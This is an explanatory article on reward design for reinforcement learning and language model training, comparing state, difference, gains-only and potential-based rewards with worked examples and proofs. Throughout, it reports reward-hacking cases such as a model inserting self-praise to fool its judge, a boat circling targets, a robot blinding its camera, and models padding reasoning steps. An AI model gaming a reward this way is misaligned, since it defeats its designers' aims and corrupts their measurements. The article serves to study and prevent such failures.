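# Rewarding improvements versus rewarding resulting states in reinforcement learning and language model training

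## What is the difference between rewarding a change and rewarding a state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more common. Engineers have long used it to train robots and game-playing systems, and they now use it to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Somebody must decide what the reward measures. It can measure the state in which the program leaves its work, or how far the program has changed that state. For example, a designer could reward a cleaning robot for a clean room or for the act of cleaning. Some ways of rewarding cleaning amount to rewarding a clean room, but others let the robot earn more reward by spreading dirt and then cleaning it up.

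### Basic terms

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe a series of steps in which the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation from the environment, such as a camera image. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that turns all its past actions and observations into probabilities for its next action.

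The state is the situation the agent has produced so far, such as a room, a code repository, a draft, or a partial solution. An episode is one run from start to finish. A reward is a number the agent receives at a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many formulations give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. The examples below use no discount unless they mention one.

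In a language model, the smallest action is choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the dynamics trivial, since each action only appends a token to the text. The reward is the hard part. When a model works as an agent with tools, treating a whole command or file edit as one action, and the files as part of the state, is more natural.

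### How a language model learns from rewards

The trainer gives the model a task, lets it make several attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more probable. The score can come from a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests. It can also come from a judge, usually another model. Leike and colleagues describe one kind of judge, a reward model, which people train by giving feedback on the agent's behaviour.

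Judges are easier to fool than rule-based checkers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. The model could raise its judge's score by inserting self-praising phrases into its predictions, without making them any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The remedy was to let a rule-based checker decide part of the reward, because self-praise has no effect on a check for correctness.

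A common algorithm for the adjustment is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments). To calculate each answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. Training makes tokens more probable in answers with a positive advantage and less probable in answers with a negative one, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If one answer in a group of four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage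 of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If all four are wrong, each has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or product. It is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show which steps helped. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with such a reward gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt fails, training makes its sound steps less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure.

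A process reward scores the intermediate steps of a response, often using a process reward model (PRM) trained to grade them. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tried, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This matches credit more closely to particular parts of the response, but it also gives the model more chances to earn reward, which could lead it to pad its reasoning.

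Outcome and process rewards differ in when the grading happens. A grade given partway through can still reward either the state at that moment or the change since the previous grade.

### Five rewards for one dirty room

Comparing the designs requires a score function Φ, also called a potential, which gives each state a number for how good or how nearly complete it is. Suppose a room has Φ = 0 when it is dirty and Φ = 1 when it is clean, and that it starts dirty in an episode of ten steps. Robot A cleans the room at step 1 and then stands still, so the room is clean at the end. Robot B cleans the room at every odd step and dumps the dirt back at every even step, so it cleans five times, dumps the dirt five times and leaves the room dirty.

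| Reward design | What it pays | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state reward | The score of the final state, once | 1 | 0 |
| Level reward | The current state's score, at every step | 10 | 5 |
| Signed difference reward | The change in score at every step, negative when the score falls | 1 | 0 |
| Gains-only reward | Every rise in score, with no charge for falls | 1 | 5 |
| Activity reward | Every action, whatever it achieves | 1 | 10 |

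Three of the designs favour robot A and two favour robot B, but whether a design rewards states or changes does not determine which robot it favours. Signed difference and gains-only designs both reward improvement in the ordinary sense, yet they rank the robots in opposite order. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a reward is safe from the fact that an agent "earns reward for improving its work".

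The agreement between signed differences and the end-state reward is no accident of the example. Write s₀ for the starting state and s₁ to s₁₀ for the states after each step. The signed differences add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₁₀) − Φ(s₉)] = Φ(s₁₀) − Φ(s₀).

When the changes in score are added up, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum, and it leaves the end-state reward minus a constant, the starting score. Subtracting the same constant from every total doesn't change the ranking. In GRPO, if all attempts in a group start from the same state and the algorithm compares their totals, subtracting the group's average also removes the constant, so the two designs give identical advantages.

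Rewarding the differences is useful because the reward comes right after the action that earned it. Robot A receives its 1 at step 1, when it cleans, instead of nine steps later, after standing still. Over hundreds of steps, such early rewards can make it much easier to find out which actions mattered, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly describes reward shaping as a way to turn sparse feedback at the end of a task into dense feedback along the way.

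The differences no longer cancel exactly when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of robot B's plain differences is about 0.34, although the room ends as dirty as it began. Potential-based shaping multiplies the later score in each difference by γ, which restores the cancellation and leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

Recent systems for language models use the same sum. *Tev* (2026) trains agents on long computer tasks and adds signed differences in a progress score to the reward for passing. The score grades only the workspace, so two attempts that reach the same workspace by different routes earn the same reward. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to a model that revises its own answers. The return is the net improvement from the first version to the last, minus penalties. The paper also shows that if the score is wrong by at most ε in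 any state, the return is wrong by at most 2ε regardless of the number of revisions, because only the first and last scores count.

A gains-only reward counts rises in score without subtracting falls, so an agent can earn reward from noise in the judge's scores. For example, if a draft's quality never changes but a noisy judge alternates between scoring it 0.5 and 0.6, ten revisions starting from a score of 0.5 produce five rises of 0.1, and the agent receives a total reward of 0.5.

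### What the agreement depends on

The sum telescopes only if each loss is penalized as much as an equal gain is rewarded. A robot that behaves like B but skips the last dumping cleans five times, dumps four times and leaves the room clean. If each cleaning earns 1 and each dumping subtracts a fraction c of that, this robot earns 5 − 4c, which is more than robot A's 1 whenever c is below 1. At c = 0.9 it still earns 1.4, and it would earn more over a longer episode. Its advantage over A disappears only when c reaches 1.

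At the full charge, the restless robot earns 1, the same as A, and the end-state reward also gives each of them 1. Neither design rewards pointless cleaning and dumping, but neither discourages it when the room ends clean. With either design, researchers who want to prevent churn, meaning repeated changes that leave the product no better, need something extra, such as the penalties in *Lifted State Policy Optimization*. A level reward does discourage churn, because the restless robot's room is clean for only six of the ten steps.

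The level reward has its own distortion because it favours speed over final quality. A robot that tidies the room to 0.6 at step 1 and stops there earns 6. A robot that spends five steps preparing and has the room spotless from step 6 onwards earns 5, although it leaves the room tidier.

The agent must also be unable to influence the starting score. Suppose a room is half clean, with a score of 0.5, and measurement begins when the robot switches on its log. A robot that switches on the log and then cleans the room raises the score to 1 and earns a signed difference of 0.5. A robot that first empties the bins onto the floor, lowering the score to 0, and then does the same earns 1. The difference reward penalizes every loss it records, but this loss happened before recording began. An end-state reward gives both robots 1, so the sabotage earns nothing extra.

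Finally, the same measure has to score both states. If a strict judge grades the first draft and a lenient one grades the second, an unchanged text can appear to improve. When the changes over a longer chain of states are added up, each intermediate score cancels only if it has the same value both times it appears in the sum.

### The vacuum agent and the office robot

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) propose judging a vacuuming agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and score well. They add that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, though that is harder than weighing the dirt.

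A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* moves the warning into the main text and changes the trick. The agent now cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. Like robot B, it is rewarded only for gains, in this case the dirt it collects. A full penalty for losses would stop it. The 1995 agent is harder to stop because it brings in dirt from outside. If the day's measurement starts after the dirt arrives, there is no recorded loss to penalize.

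The later edition's remedy is a level reward of one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with penalties for electricity and noise. It draws the general rule that a performance measure should describe what one wants in the environment, not how one thinks the agent should behave. It acknowledges that two agents can reach the same average cleanliness in very different ways, one by working steadily but indifferently and the other by alternating bursts of hard work with long rests, and that the measure scores them equally. Also, once both squares of its world are clean, the book's simple agent keeps moving between them, and it loses no points for this unless the designer adds a penalty for each move.

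The University of Washington's autumn 2022 lecture slides, *Agents*, suggest another fix, a large penalty for dumping dirt. This penalizes only the actions someone thought to name, so a robot that lets dirt in by propping the door open on a windy day avoids the penalty. A signed difference reward penalizes any fall in cleanliness, whatever the cause. That includes dirt from a visitor's muddy boots, which is less fair because the robot didn't bring it in.

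*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the example into the literature on AI accidents with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up might make messes on purpose to have more to clean. If it is rewarded for a state, such as not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes. The signed difference reward doesn't prevent this second failure, because if Φ comes from the robot's own camera, shutting the camera off raises the score from 0 to 1 and earns the full reward. Rewarding the result removes the incentive to create messes, but the robot can still gain by falsifying the measurement.

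They also consider capping the reward, and remark that the cap might have to apply to the total rather than to each time step. Under gains-only reward, Robot B never earns more than 1 in a single step, so a per-step cap of 1 changes nothing. A cap of 1 on the total makes it tie with A, even though one of the two robots has left a dirty room.

None of these texts reports an experiment with a cleaning robot. They show that the formula creates the incentive, which is enough reason to reject the formula, but they don't show how often a trained agent will learn to exploit it.

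### Mixed designs in current training

Working systems often combine several of the five designs, and each part has to be examined separately. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that predicts how a text environment will develop. Its full reward has a term for the quality of the final prediction, a term for the average quality at intermediate points, which works like a level reward, and a term for the gain over a baseline prediction made from the raw history. The gain term is gains-only, since it is zero whenever the model does no better than the baseline. The model receives it only once per attempt, so it cannot accumulate reward by repeating a cycle. A milder drawback is that this term does not distinguish a useless intermediate state from a harmful one.

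*3SPO* (2026), a method for training language model agents, adds together a bonus for reaching a state not yet seen in the current attempt, a signed difference in how difficult the state is, and a reward for completing the task. The bonus is close to an activity reward, although returning to an old state earns nothing. The weight on the signed difference depends on how often the agent has visited the state it is leaving. A step from a familiar state to a better, unfamiliar one therefore counts almost in full, while the step back counts for very little. As a result, a round trip can earn a net positive reward, because the loss is counted but weighted less than the gain. This effect lasts until the agent has visited the second state often enough for the two weights to become equal.

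## When does a reward for progress pay an agent to go in circles?

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent whose main reward comes too rarely to learn from. It can make training much faster, but if the added rewards are chosen carelessly, the agent can get more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task. This has happened in real training runs, and a theorem from 1999 describes a kind of added reward that avoids it.

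### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

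This was a gains-only reward. A circle of radius r around the start brings the bicycle 2r closer to a distant goal on one half of the lap and 2r further away on the other. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, the agent was rewarded for 40 to 100 metres of progress on each lap, even though it ended where it began.

Later accounts blur the difference between rewarding approach and rewarding nearness. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, write that the bicycle rode in small circles and so obtained reward "for moving near the goal". In the original description, the bicycle circled the start and was rewarded for approaching the goal. A reward for being near the goal would be a level reward, which the agent could collect by any route that stayed close. A perfect circle around the goal would have earned no reward for approaching,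 since the distance to the goal would never have changed.

Forbes and colleagues also retell a case from the 1999 paper that contains the theorem. A soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. This is an activity reward because every touch counted, whether or not it helped score a goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game does not directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed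 into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players and higher than it could have earned by finishing the course normally.

The bicycle had to undo its progress before it could repeat it, but the boat did not, because the game replaced its targets. A signed difference reward would remove the gain from circling in both cases, but for the boat the choice of score function Φ matters. If Φ counts the targets that are currently down, the agent loses a point whenever one reappears, so the three in the lagoon can never add more than three points in total. This would also penalize a boat that races properly while targets reappear behind it. Distance along the course is a better choice, because a lap of the lagoon brings the boat back to the same point and earns zero.

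### A bicycle problem small enough to calculate

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions followed by a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move from the last position into the goal gives 100. A direct ride from the first position takes three moves between positions and one into the goal, so its total reward without discounting is 97.

If the agent also receives a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, with no extra penalty for moving away, a step forward gives a reward of 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip between neighbouring positions therefore adds 1 to the agent's total. Every extra round trip raises the total as long as the agent still has time to reach the goal afterwards, so with no time limit it never has a reason to stop.

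Whether the agent goes in circles depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of b, a round trip earns b − 2, so a bonus of 1 would leave the direct ride as the best policy. Forbes and colleagues describe a common practice based on this, in which designers scale down the extra reward until the bad behaviour disappears. They point out that this may also make the reward less helpful, and that it carries no general guarantee. We can find the threshold in this example because we know every state and cost, but the designer of a large environment usually can't.

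The other repair is to subtract 3 for every move away from the goal. A step back now earns −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. A direct ride earns 106, which is 9 more than without the bonus, and every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9, however much it wanders. The bonuses are now differences in a potential that rises from 0 at the first position to 9 at the last and stays at 9 in the goal.

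### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. Their setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor γ, and a reward R for each transition. To shape the reward, the trainer adds a second function F to R. F is potential-based if there is a function Φ on states such that

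F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the old state, a the action and s′ the new state. The theorem states that the policies that are optimal for R + F are then exactly the policies that are optimal for R.

The discounted sum of the added rewards shows why. Written out, it begins

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The scores of the other intermediate states cancel in the same way, so after T steps the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1, the scores are bounded and the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change.

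Klassen gives the proof in terms of action values. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything that follows:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

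Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The values of any fixed policy also shift by this amount, so a nearly optimal policy remains just as close to optimal.

The theorem allows any Φ, but some choices help more than others. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best expected return from each state. With that potential, the best achievable shaped return is zero from every state, and the agent can tell from a single step whether an action was a mistake. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate.

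Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a successful step towards the goal raises it by 1.25. Away from the walls, the random moves cancel on average, so an attempt to move towards the goal gets an average bonus of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which offsets the −1 for the step. An attempt to move away gets a total reward of about −2. Without shaping, both attempts would get −1, and the agent would have to reach the goal many times to learn which was better.

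A second grid had numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order, and the potential rose with each flag. The state included a record of the flags collected so far, so returning to a flag changed Φ only through the effect of distance. Without that record, a designer might give a bonus for arriving at a flag, and the agent could step on and off it repeatedly, like the boat circling its targets. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping with this kind of potential helped the agent learn faster to reach its series of goals.

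### What the converse does and doesn't rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If no Φ produces a given F, then adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment. Apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive constant, potential-based additions are the only ones safe in every environment.

The converse concerns bonuses that are safe in every environment, so it does not imply that every other bonus does harm wherever a designer uses it. The bonus of 1 in Klassen's row of positions has no penalty for moving back and is not potential-based, yet the direct ride remains best. A designer who knows the environment well can sometimes use such a bonus safely, but its safety depends on that environment and is not guaranteed by the formula.

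The theorem also does not fix a bad main reward. If R is the CoastRunners score, the lagoon policy remains optimal after potential-based shaping. Nor does the theorem guarantee faster learning. A potential that increases in the wrong direction leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it steers an untrained agent the wrong way at first.

### A reward earns nothing around every loop only if it is a difference

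Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, a method for training agents on long visual tasks, prove a shorter result that deals with loops directly. They consider a progress reward F(φ, ψ) that depends only on the old score φ and the new score ψ, both between 0 and 1, without discounting. They call F loop-neutral if the rewards add up to zero around every sequence of scores that ends where it started. The theorem says that F is loop-neutral if and only if there is a function h such that

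F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

One direction is the familiar telescoping sum, which comes to zero around any closed loop.

For the other direction, assume that F is loop-neutral and define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from 0 to x. The rewards for going from 0 to x and back must sum to zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop 0 → φ → ψ → 0 has rewards h(φ), F(φ, ψ) and −h(ψ), which must also sum to zero, so F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

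The proof uses loops of at most three steps, so a designer can start testing a formula on very short loops. A gains-only reward fails on 0 → 1 → 0, which earns 1, and a partial penalty for the loss reduces that total but leaves it positive. A level reward fails on a shorter loop, because an agent that stays at φ earns φ at every step.

Chen and colleagues use this last failure to show how a level reward can favour leaving a task unfinished. Suppose a task has four equally weighted parts, the last of which is giving the answer, and an episode has ten steps. One agent completes the first three parts in its first step and then waits without ever answering. Its score is 0.75 at every step, for a total of 7.5. Another agent makes steady progress and finishes at step ten, for a total of 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5. The level reward is therefore higher for the agent that never answers, and the gap grows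 with the length of the episode. Rewarding signed differences instead gives the first agent a total of 0.75 and the second a total of 1.

The function h doesn't have to be the score itself. With h(x) = x², a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 earns 0.03, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.17. A designer who thinks the last improvements are the hardest can therefore reward them more, as long as the penalty for losing them is just as large as the reward for making them.

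Weighting losses more heavily than gains also stops an agent from gaining reward by going in circles, although a loop in which the score changes then has a negative total reward instead of zero. But this weighting can discourage good work that makes things worse before it makes them better. A robot that pulls the furniture into the middle of a room might lower the score by 0.5, then raise it by 0.6 once it has cleaned the corners and put everything back. Signed differences give it a total reward of 0.1. If losses count double, the total is −0.4, and the robot would get more reward by leaving the corners dirty.

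Loop-neutrality is useful when something else already defines the goal and the progress reward is only supposed to help the agent find it. Not every good reward needs to be loop-neutral. The level reward in the vacuum example is meant to keep the floor clean, so it should reward an agent for remaining in a good state.

### Shaping as a gradient

The name "potential" comes from physics. The energy stored by lifting a weight depends only on its starting and final heights, not on the route between them. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this comparison formal. It treats states as points in a graph and possible transitions as arrows between them. The gradient of Φ along an arrow is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the return over a trajectory corresponds to a line integral, which adds up a quantity along a path.

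In physics, a force field is conservative if the energy needed to go from one place to another does not depend on the path. Similarly, Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative if any two infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. Every potential-based reward with a bounded potential is conservative, and they show that, conversely, every conservative reward is the gradient of some potential. A gains-only reward is not conservative, because an agent can collect more reward each time it goes around a loop.

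This approach also strengthens the converse of the shaping theorem. The original version requires F to be safe under all possible dynamics, including ones the designer knows to be impossible. Jenner and colleagues let the designer rule out some transitions in advance, such as diagonal moves or moves through known walls in a grid. Under certain conditions on the remaining transitions, potential-based shaping is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies in every environment that obeys these restrictions. Knowing that some transitions are impossible may therefore not be enough to justify an unbalanced bonus.

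### What discounting does to plain differences

In the ten-step cleaning example, the robot that cleaned and dumped in turn earned 0.34 from plain discounted differences, although it left the room dirty. To see where this surplus comes from, follow one score Φ(s_t) through an endless episode. It counts positively with weight γ^(t−1) when the agent arrives in the state, and negatively with weight γ^t one step later. These weights don't cancel. They leave γ^(t−1)(1 − γ)Φ(s_t), and adding this up over all the steps gives

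Σ γ^t [Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Φ(s_(t+1)),

with t running from 0 to infinity. The first term on the right is a constant. The second is a level reward multiplied by 1 − γ. Plain differences with discounting therefore reward the agent for holding a good state, and for reaching it early.

In an endless version of the cleaning example, the room starts dirty with Φ = 0, a clean room has Φ = 1, and γ = 0.9. One robot cleans once and then stands still. The other alternates forever between cleaning the room and dumping the dirt back.

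| Reward design | Cleans once | Alternates forever |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differences, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | 0.53 |
| Gains-only reward | 1 | 5.26 |
| Potential-based shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0 |

Under gains-only reward, the restless robot earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. Under plain differences it earns a tenth as much, because the room is clean after every second step and each clean step is worth 1 − γ, but plain differences still rank the robots sensibly.

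Potential-based shaping gives both robots a discounted total of zero. The robot that cleans once earns 0.9 for cleaning, then loses 0.1 at every later step, since staying in a state with Φ = 1 earns 0.9 − 1. After discounting, these losses add up to −0.9 and cancel the initial reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares shaping methods for robot locomotion, describes potential-based rewards as giving returns for improvement. That is a good summary, but with discounting, an agent in a state where the potential is positive has to improve slightly to avoid a negative shaping reward.

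The theorem requires the zero for both robots. Potential-based shaping must not favor one behavior over another, so the main reward has to make a clean room the goal. In a finite episode without discounting, however, signed differences add up to the final score minus a constant, so they can serve as the whole reward.

Plain differences can distort a main reward even though they don't favour endless alternation. Suppose the robot is in a clean room and could leave for another job that earns r at every step, but the room would then become dirty at once and stay dirty. With γ = 0.9, the job is worth 10r. If the main reward values only the job, the robot should take it whenever r is positive. Plain differences subtract 1 for the lost cleanliness and nothing for staying, so the robot refuses any job with r below 0.1. Potential-based shaping also subtracts 1 for leaving, but its small losses for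 staying add up to 1 as well, so the robot takes the job whenever r is positive.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The argument so far assumes that the final potential term is zero or the same whatever the agent does. When an episode ends after N steps, the added rewards sum to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent can influence s_N. For example, an undiscounted episode might start at a potential of 0 and have two exits. Exit A has a main reward of 1 and a potential of 0, while exit B has a main reward of 0.5 and a potential of 0.8. With shaping, the agent earns 1 at A and 1.3 at B, so it prefers B even though A has the higher main reward.

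Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the standard remedy, which is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, wherever the agent is. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. With this correction, the agent earns 1 at exit A and 0.5 at exit B. Klassen's row of positions doesn't need the correction. Its goal has a potential of 9, but every completed ride ends at that goal and receives the same 9.

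Some designers will prefer to keep the final potential rather than set it to zero, so that an agent that runs out of time with most of a task complete gets partial credit. Training methods that add signed progress to a reward for passing also give this credit, unless they subtract the accumulated progress at the end. This changes the objective to "pass, and otherwise get as far as possible". That may be a good objective, but the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy for it is also the best policy for passing alone.

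Potentials that change during training cause a different problem. Suppose an agent goes from state A to state B and back while the trainer updates the model that scores them. The first version scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, so the outward step earns 0.2. The updated version scores both states at 0.5, so the return step earns 0. The agent gains 0.2 from the loop because the scores changed between the two steps.

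The remedy is to score a state each time the agent reaches it and use that score in both differences. Forbes and colleagues attribute the general result to Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who showed that a potential may depend on time if each difference has the form γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t). Every intermediate score then cancels even if the scoring model has since changed, though the rule about the end of the episode still applies.

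Consistent scores can also be wrong. A mistaken score in the middle of an episode cancels out of the total, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can still affect the credit for the steps just before and after it. One step looks too good and the other too bad, so an algorithm that adjusts each action according to that action's own reward will learn something false from both.

Some attempts to extend the theorem have failed. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed turning an existing reward into a potential-based one by letting the potential depend on actions and time. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues (2022) later proved that this method preserves optimality only for the first action of a trajectory, so later actions may not be optimal for the original reward. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative restores the original objective by gradually reducing the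 weight of the extra reward to zero during training.

### Exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses are a hard test of unbalanced rewards because they are meant to reward change for its own sake. These bonuses, also called intrinsic motivation, give the agent something to pursue where the main reward is almost always zero. A simple version rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, and others reward it for events that a model failed to predict.

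RIDE, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, rewards an agent for the size of the change that its action makes in a learned representation of the state. This size is never negative, so opening a door and closing it again would earn the reward twice. To limit this, RIDE divides the reward by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. The hundredth arrival earns a tenth as much as the first. Repetition still earns some reward, but a hundred arrivals together earn only about 19 times as much as the first.

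NovelD, another exploration method, uses a gains-only reward that counts a rise in novelty from one state to the next and treats a fall as zero. The agent can collect this reward only on its first visit to a state within an episode, so walking back and forth across the boundary of the explored area earns nothing more. The same restriction would work for a progress score if the agent earned a reward only for beating its previous best. Repeatedly cleaning and dirtying a room would then earn no more than cleaning it once. As with a cap on the total reward, though, the room could still end up dirty.

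Visit counts offer little protection when the environment keeps producing new states. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which a simulated maze contained a screen that showed random images. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations became "addicted" to watching it. A method that counts exact images would treat each new image as a first visit. Forbes and colleagues add that Whidden encountered a natural version of the problem in 2023 while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the bushes are visually noisy.

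Their own solution is to convert the bonuses into potential-based form. They extend shaping to potentials that can depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier episodes, and prove that the optimal policies don't change if a condition on the end of the episode holds. The first method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), is a special case of a broader family, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which they prove includes every possible form of potential-based shaping.

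An example without discounting shows how such a conversion is possible. Let the potential be the total of all the bonuses the agent has received so far in the episode. The difference between two successive potentials is then the latest bonus, so the agent receives each bonus as usual. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses the whole total. A robot that earned five bonuses by cleaning and dirtying a room would therefore finish with a net bonus of zero, as would a robot that earned one, so only the main reward would distinguish between them.

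Forbes and colleagues tested their methods in two small environments, MiniGrid DoorKey and Cliff Walking. The converted bonuses prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training. Some GRM methods did better than both PBIM and the original bonus. The methods need almost no extra computation, but the proofs require that a bonus not depend on the future. This requirement excludes most bonuses for "empowerment", which measure how strongly an agent's actions influence later states.

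The guarantee concerns the policy that is best once learning is complete. An agent that is still learning may chase the bonuses before it discovers that they are later deducted, especially if the deduction comes hundreds of steps later. An algorithm that looks only at the total reward of each attempt has the opposite problem. In the bookkeeping example, the converted bonuses in every attempt add up to zero, so they would have no effect on training if GRPO compared only those totals. To benefit from them, the algorithm has to credit individual steps.

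## Does rewarding each reasoning step lead to padding?

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in writing, each partial solution is a state, and a process reward model (PRM) can score each one. Rewarding the model with the sum of those scores is a level reward. The total grows with the number of steps, so it has the same fault as the level reward in Chen and colleagues' example, where an agent that waited received more reward than one that finished. A language model controls how many steps it writes, and several research groups have seen models fill their solutions with steps that do not help solve the problem.

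### Choosing answers versus training on scores

A PRM can help without changing the model. The model writes many solutions to a problem, the PRM scores the steps, and a program keeps the solution that scores best. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used step scores mainly in this way, with a PRM trained on human judgements of individual steps. According to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), that dataset has 800,000 labels for only 12,000 problems.

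Using the scores as a training reward is different, because training changes the model to score higher. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tried step rewards on mathematical word problems in 2022. According to *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the gain over rewarding final answers alone was quite small, and the later attempt in *DeepSeekMath* gained only 1 to 2 percent.

A PRM that is good at choosing answers can still make a bad reward. When it chooses among finished solutions, its mistakes matter only if the language model writes something that triggers them, but training makes high-scoring solutions more common, including those the PRM overrated. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also point out that programs for choosing answers typically judge a solution by its lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds the scores up. An extra step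 with a positive score therefore raises the sum, though it can never raise the lowest score.

### What a sum of step scores rewards

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of work up to April 2025, gives the objective for step rewards as the expected value of R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K, where R_k is the reward for step k. Under this objective, a model earns 2.85 for solving a problem in three useful steps that each score 0.95, but 9 for writing ten trivial steps that each score 0.9.

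Adding a reward for the right answer doesn't necessarily correct this. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives step scores a weight of 1 and a correct final answer a weight of 5. With those weights, the three useful steps and a correct answer earn 7.85, less than the ten trivial steps earn with no answer.

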